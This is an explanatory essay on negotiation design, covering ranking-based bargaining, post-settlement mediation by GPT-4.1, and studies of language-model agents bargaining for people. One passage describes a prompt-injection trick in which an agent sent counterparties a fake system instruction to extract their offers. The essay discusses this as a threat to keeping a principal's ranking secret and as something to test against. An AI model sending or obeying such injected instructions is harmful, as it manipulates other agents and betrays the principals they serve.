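If the numbers reflect the colleagues' attitudes to risk, both prefer London in case 1 and both prefer the coin toss in case 2. The coin toss guarantees half the best total only on average, and after it one colleague gets a favourite city while the other gets a third or fourth choice.

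### Trades across issues

When a deal has several parts, a ranking of complete packages contains some information about intensity. Suppose the colleagues must choose between Paris and London and between May and September. A prefers Paris by 2 units and May by 40. B prefers London by 85 and September by 5. Separate rankings of the cities and months show only that they disagree about both. Their rankings of the four packages also show that A cares more about the month and B cares more about the city.

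| Place | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris in May | London in September |
| 2 | London in May | London in May |
| 3 | Paris in September | Paris in September |
| 4 | London in September | Paris in May |

London in May is the only package in both parties' top two, so it is the rational compromise and the equilibrium deal, whoever goes first. It also has the highest total value. Each colleague gives way on the issue they care less about, and the agents find this trade using only rankings.

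This works because A's ranking shows that the month matters more to A than the city. The ranking doesn't show whether the month matters more to A than the city does to B. A list of packages also soon becomes too long for a person to rank. People overlook simpler gains too. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a review of 32 studies in which parties sometimes wanted the same thing on an issue but failed to choose it in about one in five agreements.

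### Improving a deal after agreement

Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985 that parties should first reach a deal in the usual way and then let a neutral third party look for a better one. The new deal replaces the old one only if both parties accept it. He called this a post-settlement settlement. It suits people who can rank deals but not put numbers on them, because each party only has to decide whether the new deal is better than the old one, and nobody has to compare one party's gain with the other's.

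Yang and Nyarko of Stanford University tested the idea with a language model as the third party. In January 2026, 344 adults in the United States negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. The seller was a geography teacher who had bought it by mistake, and the buyer owned a small business. Each participant received $3 and could earn up to $3 more for a good final agreement. The researchers told participants they were not competing with each other for this bonus.

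In half of the experiment, the pair's own agreement was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately for three minutes after the pair had agreed. It had the agreement and the chat transcript, but not the participants' confidential instructions. Participants could, however, paste in anything they wanted. A second stage of the system combined the two interviews into one proposal, which each side could accept or refuse.

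Both sides accepted in 65 of 75 pairs (87 per cent). In nine pairs only one side accepted, and in one pair neither did. Average satisfaction with the final agreement was 5.64 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.90 among pairs without the model, a difference of 0.74 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.38 to 1.11). Participants with the model also rated the agreement 0.71 points fairer.

The model left the price unchanged in 73 of its 75 proposals. Every proposal contained other terms, such as a payment date or an arrangement for transferring the domain, compared with 12 of the 75 agreements that these pairs had reached by themselves. Yang and Nyarko argue that people can speak more freely once the price is fixed. For example, a buyer with an urgent product launch would hide the deadline while haggling, but can reveal it afterwards to get a quick transfer.

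Earlier systems did much worse, according to Yang and Nyarko's figures. These systems asked each side for a numerical utility model before the talks, then calculated packages that would improve on the deal.

| System | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rangaswamy and Shell, 1997 | 14 with an inefficient deal that reached the post-settlement stage | 6 reopened the deal, 3 improved it |
| Inspire, studied in 2016 | 163 with an inefficient deal | 52 entered the post-settlement stage, 21 improved the deal |
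| Yang and Nyarko, 2026 | 75 with any deal | 65 accepted the proposal |

In the 1997 study, participants said their preferences had shifted during the talks, so the calculated packages no longer appealed to them. Inspire did not let people revise their preferences at that stage. Both systems also required the parties to start negotiating again, whereas with the language model they described their current interests and then had only to answer yes or no.

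The success rates are not directly comparable because the earlier studies counted improvements in scored utilities, while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. They treated acceptance by both sides as a sign that the new deal was better for at least one and worse for neither. That is a reasonable inference if people judge their own interests well, but the participants knew that the system was looking for "win-win improvements" and that their bonus depended on terms other than price. Either fact could have made a longer agreement look better to them than it was.

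Yang and Nyarko acknowledge other limits. They used a single low-stakes scenario and asked about satisfaction immediately afterwards, without checking whether the added terms proved useful. The comparison group had no conversation after the deal, so the attention itself may have caused some of the increase. A fairer test would interview both groups and score the agreements on several issues.

For the retreat, this method could not simply replace Paris with London in case 1, because Paris is efficient and A would refuse London even though the loss is only 2 units. The third party would have to add something A wants, such as the choice of hotel or a later say over the dates. It could find such additions only by asking about matters the original list left out.

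Parties who expect a second stage may also hold back in the first. The participants with the model knew in advance that there would be a second stage, but they showed no sign of saving terms other than price for it. Such terms appeared in 16 per cent of their initial agreements, compared with about 10 per cent in the other group. However, each participant negotiated only once. People who used the system regularly could learn to concede less at the start, especially if its proposals sometimes changed the price.

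## Handing the negotiation to an AI agent

A few lines of ordinary code can play the maxmin strategy. But firms and individuals increasingly negotiate through language models, which read instructions and write the next message. As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test how language models bargain from rankings alone or under the no-repeat rule.

The closest study to this setting is *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026). It puts five agents on each side of a market and gives each agent a ranking of those on the other side, with an outside option in sixth place. This is a matching problem, in which a mechanism pairs up many participants, rather than a negotiation between two parties over one deal. The evidence on bargaining comes from agents that haggle over money. It shows how well models follow instructions and keep secrets, which matters under any procedure.

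### Agents that know the payoffs

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. The buyer knew whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The buyer and seller took turns making offers for up to ten rounds.

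These agents had far more information than A's agent, which has no payoffs and no prior. Their instructions contained the payoff formulas, the probabilities of high and low demand, and the rate at which delay reduced each side's profit. An agent could therefore work out what any offer was worth to its own side and estimate what it was worth to the other.

In the main block of 2,160 negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The agents reached agreement 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the highest possible joint profit, before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in Liang and Xu's benchmark equilibrium. The strongest models took more rounds than the weakest (3.25 against 2.75) but made more profitable deals.

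Some agents accepted offers that would lose them money, even though they were instructed to reject such offers. How often this happened is more useful to know than the agreement rate or the number of rounds, which mean little in no-repeat alternating offers because every negotiation ends in a deal and delay carries no penalty.

| Models | Negotiations that ended in a money-losing deal |
|---|---|
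| Each provider's strongest | 0.0% |
| Each provider's middle model | 0.6% |
| Each provider's weakest | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B made nearly all of these mistakes. Their mistake rates were 36.2 and 20.0 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third model in the weakest group. The first two models were the only ones of the nine that do not reason before they answer. They were also the oldest, so the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

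A's agent has to follow the same kind of rule, refusing the three lowest-ranked cities and accepting the rest. Its rule is easier to apply because it only has to find a city on a list and count its remaining refusals. In 79 per cent of the money-losing deals, the buyer had agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and to see this it had to estimate sales under uncertain demand. A model that fails at the buyer's task might succeed at A's, but nobody seems to have measured this.

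The equilibrium poorly predicted how the agents would divide the profit. When the buyer was the impatient side, its equilibrium share was about 13 per cent, but the models playing the buyer got 40 per cent. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share also varied by provider: 70 per cent with Alibaba's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 40 per cent with OpenAI's. We therefore can't assume that two language models that know both rankings would settle on Paris or London, as the equilibrium analysis of the retreat predicts.

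The maxmin guarantee holds whichever model B uses, so what needs testing is whether A's own model plays that strategy.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) found that a model may not use the best strategy even when that strategy is simple. They tested two models in sealed-bid auctions where no bidder can do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials. The other usually bid close to its true value but matched it in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

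### Prices and rankings in Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents that bargained for people over their real belongings. In December 2025, Claude, the company's language model, interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on the company's messaging platform. They had no set protocol and could not consult the employees they represented. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

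Anthropic ran the same market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For items that sold in more than one run, Opus agents sold for $2.68 more on average and bought for $2.45 less. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One seller's broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

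Before they learned which run was real, participants ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales that their agents had made for them. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Of these, 17 ranked the Opus bundle higher and 11 ranked the Haiku bundle higher.

Even if each person had been equally likely to prefer either bundle, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether people tended to prefer what Opus got them.

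The prices and the rankings also measure different things. The price comparison measures how well the agent haggled over the same item, while the ranking covers everything the agent bought and sold, which differed between bundles. Someone who saved $5 but missed the one book they wanted could reasonably rank that bundle lower. Anthropic stresses another possibility, that people with the weaker model got worse deals without noticing. Participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

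Both explanations may be partly true, and either is a reason not to judge an agent by one number. A good price doesn't show that the agent pursued what its principal most wanted, and a satisfied principal may not know that a better deal was available. For an agent with only a ranking, the natural measure of success is where the deal falls in that ranking, though errors in the ranking make this measure less reliable.

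One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The snowboard suited his taste, but the agent had no information about what he already had, and a short interview can easily miss such facts.

### What the principal's instructions change

Some Project Deal participants told their agents to bargain hard, and others asked them to be nice to colleagues. The aggressive instructions made no significant difference to what people paid or received after Anthropic adjusted for the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

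Other experiments found that an agent's instructions strongly affect its results. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. A language model scored the instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall, mainly because they reached agreement more often, but in negotiations over several issues they earned fewer points per deal than colder agents. Dominant agents got more from the deals they made but were less likely to reach one.

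Warmth should lose much of its benefit under the no-repeat rule, because the talks can't break down. It might still help with a human counterparty who would otherwise retaliate, but it can't change the reply of an agent that follows a fixed rule.

Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), they report that the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. The results depended on who wrote the instructions, and the writer's gender and personality helped to predict them, although the agents had no information about either. People also differed in their ability to get an agent to pursue their actual aims, which the researchers call machine fluency.

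The contrast with Project Deal may come from who wrote the instructions. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and the answers went into a standard prompt format, which could have evened out differences in skill. Anthropic also tested only one feature, aggressiveness, whereas Imas and colleagues looked at everything that varied between prompt writers.

A ranking further reduces the author's influence. If ordinary code computes the moves, two people who submit the same ranking get the same play, however well they write. Writing skill still matters earlier, because someone who describes their preferences poorly may end up with the wrong ranking.

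### Delegates and advisers

Instead of handing over the whole negotiation, A could have an adviser recommend each move and still make every decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared advising with delegating in an experiment with 243 people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an adviser that proposed moves, one with a coach that commented on the person's own plans, and one with a delegate that acted without asking. The same language model powered all three, and people could choose on each turn whether to use it.

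When asked which they would choose for another game, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate, 15 per cent the coach, and the rest none of them. But only access to the delegate seemed to raise the groups' total gains. Groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible gains in an earlier experiment, and access to the delegate added an estimated 8.4 percentage points. This effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10).

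Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people changing or ignoring good advice, often in favour of cautious one-for-one swaps. Time pressure may also have contributed, since players had 60 seconds for each turn and the model took more than ten of them to respond.

In no-repeat alternating offers, advisory software can tell A exactly how overriding its advice would change the guarantee. For example, if A wants to refuse an opening offer of Tokyo, the software can warn that the guarantee would drop to New York. A may still want to take the risk, perhaps for good reasons that the ranking doesn't contain. A delegate that sees only the ranking can't weigh those reasons.

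### Who computes the moves

A designer can give a language model the ranking and the rules and let it choose every move. Alternatively, the model can interview A and later explain the result, while ordinary code bargains by the best-first rule.

A third, intermediate design lets the model choose which outcome from the guaranteed set to propose, while code determines when to accept. The table compares all three designs, assuming that the recorded ranking is correct and that the platform enforces the rules.

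| | Model chooses every move | Model proposes within limits | Code chooses every move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gets a city from its guaranteed set | only if the model avoids costly mistakes | yes | yes |
| The deal is efficient if both sides use this design | not assured | not assured | yes |
| A's ranking stays private | only if the model keeps it secret | only if the model keeps it secret | yes, apart from what the moves reveal |
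| The agent can use what it learns during the talks | in any way | in choosing what to propose | only if the code provides for it |

The intermediate design keeps the guarantee but may lose efficiency. For instance, A's model could open with Los Angeles because it seems a friendlier suggestion than Paris.

In return for this loss, the model can try to learn what B wants and choose its proposals accordingly. Current models would probably not do this well. In the car-purchase experiment of Cosentino and colleagues, agents identified the other side's priorities but often failed to benefit from knowing them, and their final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. When the researchers made agents state before each offer what they would concede and what they wanted in return, individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. A model's account of its strategy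 is therefore weak evidence that it is bargaining well.

Several systems already put code between the model and the other side. Albayaydh and Zhao's software checks each message against the rules of the procedure before delivering it. With a fixed procedure, both of their models reached agreement in every trial, compared with about 97 and 93 per cent in free conversation. *LLM-X* (2026) describes an exchange for personal agents in which gateways check the format of every counter-offer and enforce limits such as deadlines. These checks can block a repeated proposal or a late reply. They don't protect A's guarantee without access to A's ranking, so A's own software has to check for legal moves that would harm A.

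The designer also needs a plan for when the model doesn't respond. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament between several kinds of negotiating agent, in which each call to a language model had a 90-second limit and at most two retries. If the retries also failed, the agent forfeited that day's negotiation. In no-repeat alternating offers, code that follows the best-first rule could supply the missing move instead.

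### Keeping the ranking secret

Language models can reveal information that code would never send. One agent in Vaccaro and colleagues' competition sent its counterparties a message that looked like a system instruction. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the message asked for three offers, from the opening offer to the best and final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answers. The agent was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparties rated the experience poorly.

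A similar trick in the retreat negotiation could make A's agent reveal its four acceptable cities. B's agent would then be an informed counterparty and could make A settle for Tokyo.

Telling the model to keep the ranking secret may not be enough. It is safer to withhold the ranking from any model that exchanges messages with B's agent. The model that interviews A can pass the ranking to the code and take no part in the negotiation. If B's agent expects some conversation, a separate model can write it, given only the proposal the code has already chosen.

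Agents can still reveal private information when conversation is banned. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models bargained over a price by exchanging only numbers, and two small models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, still revealed early the lowest price they would accept as sellers. In the retreat negotiation, following the best-first rule reveals A's favourite city in the opening proposal, but the rest of the ranking only gradually, if the talks continue.

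### Finding mistakes in the log

An AI agent can reach a deal in every negotiation and still serve its principal badly. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) bases its standard on the American law of agency, which requires an agent to be loyal, stay within its authority, keep confidences, and act with candour and diligence. Most tests report agreement rates and gains, which do not measure whether an agent fulfils these duties.

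A better check is to read the log move by move, which requires the software to save the interview, the recorded ranking, every proposal and reply, and every message. The main failures appear in the log as follows.

| Failure | Sign in the log |
|---|---|
| Accepting an outcome outside the guaranteed set | The agent still had enough refusals to block the outcome it accepted |
| Refusing an acceptable outcome | The agent used a refusal that it needed for a worse outcome |
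| Proposing from the refusable set | The proposal is one that the agent would have refused from the other side |
| Revealing the ranking | A message to the other side says which outcomes the principal prefers or would accept |
| Misreading the principal | The recorded ranking conflicts with what the principal said in the interview |

Suppose a language model chooses every move for A, and the negotiation produces the log below. The checking software adds the last column, which shows the worst city A might still have to accept if its agent played the maxmin strategy from then on.

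| Round | What happened | Worst city for A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Tokyo |
| 1 | A's agent proposes Paris and adds that Los Angeles, London or Tokyo would also be fine. B's agent refuses. | Tokyo |
| 2 | B's agent proposes Tokyo. A's agent refuses. | New York |
| 3 | A's agent proposes Buenos Aires, expecting a refusal. B's agent accepts. | Buenos Aires |

A gets its sixth choice and B its fifth, although both would have preferred any of the four cities A's agent named in round 1.

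B's agent cannot make the last column worse, so any drop comes from a mistake or a gamble by A's agent. In round 2, A's agent gave up its guarantee of Tokyo by using a refusal it needed for New York. In round 3, it offered a city from A's refusable set. B's agent had only two refusals left and needed them for Rome and New York, so a cautious agent would accept.

If B's agent had refused Buenos Aires, four cities would have remained, and A's agent could have blocked both New York and Rome. A would then have been sure of London or better, and the gamble would have looked clever judged by its result. The drop in the last column while the proposal was open would still have shown the risk. An agent that deliberately plays the full-information equilibrium strategy accepts such drops as part of its plan, but A should know about them in advance.

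The column didn't change in round 1, even though the message may have been the most damaging mistake. Paris is B's third choice, so a cautious agent that knew nothing about A would have accepted it. B's agent learned from the message that it could probably get Tokyo instead. A leak lowers A's chances of doing better than the guarantee but doesn't change the guarantee itself.

The moves alone can't prove that a leak happened. An uninformed agent would also refuse Paris and propose Tokyo if B's favourite were Tokyo and Paris were among B's bottom three. A reviewer therefore has to read the messages, or have another model search them for statements about A's preferences.

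Misreading the principal is the hardest failure to find. Suppose the interviewing model had wrongly recorded New York as A's fourth choice and Tokyo as A's fifth. Even code that played perfectly would then have made the refusal in round 2, because it was correct according to the recorded ranking, and the software would not have flagged an error. Only A, or a check of the ranking against the interview, could have revealed the mistake.

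### Testing a model before it negotiates

A designer who wants the model to choose its own moves can test it first. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), agents representing three groups voted on plans. To qualify, a model had to make at least 23 of 24 decisions correctly and reject all six offers that would have harmed its group and that its vote could have blocked. The second condition matters more for A, because a single wrong acceptance ends the talks.

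With seven cities, the designer can test every decision A's agent might face about whether to accept or refuse a proposal. There are only 441 situations in which the agent must answer a proposal and can still refuse, 224 if it goes first and 217 if it goes second. The code can compute the correct answer to each under the maxmin strategy. Because a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, the designer should test each situation several times.

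A wrong answer may mean that the model misread the ranking or miscounted its refusals. The tasks in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) can help show which error occurred. In these tasks, a model must say where an option stands in someone's ranking, which of two options that person prefers, and which options are in their top few. Some rankings are incomplete, and the correct answer is then that the information is insufficient. A model that interviews people also needs to recognize when information is missing. If A has never compared Tokyo with New York, the model should ask A instead of guessing.

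These tests should also include messages from the other side, such as the fake system instruction from the competition. A model might answer all 441 questions correctly when it sees only the list and the proposal, but still accept Rome when the proposal comes with a persuasive message.
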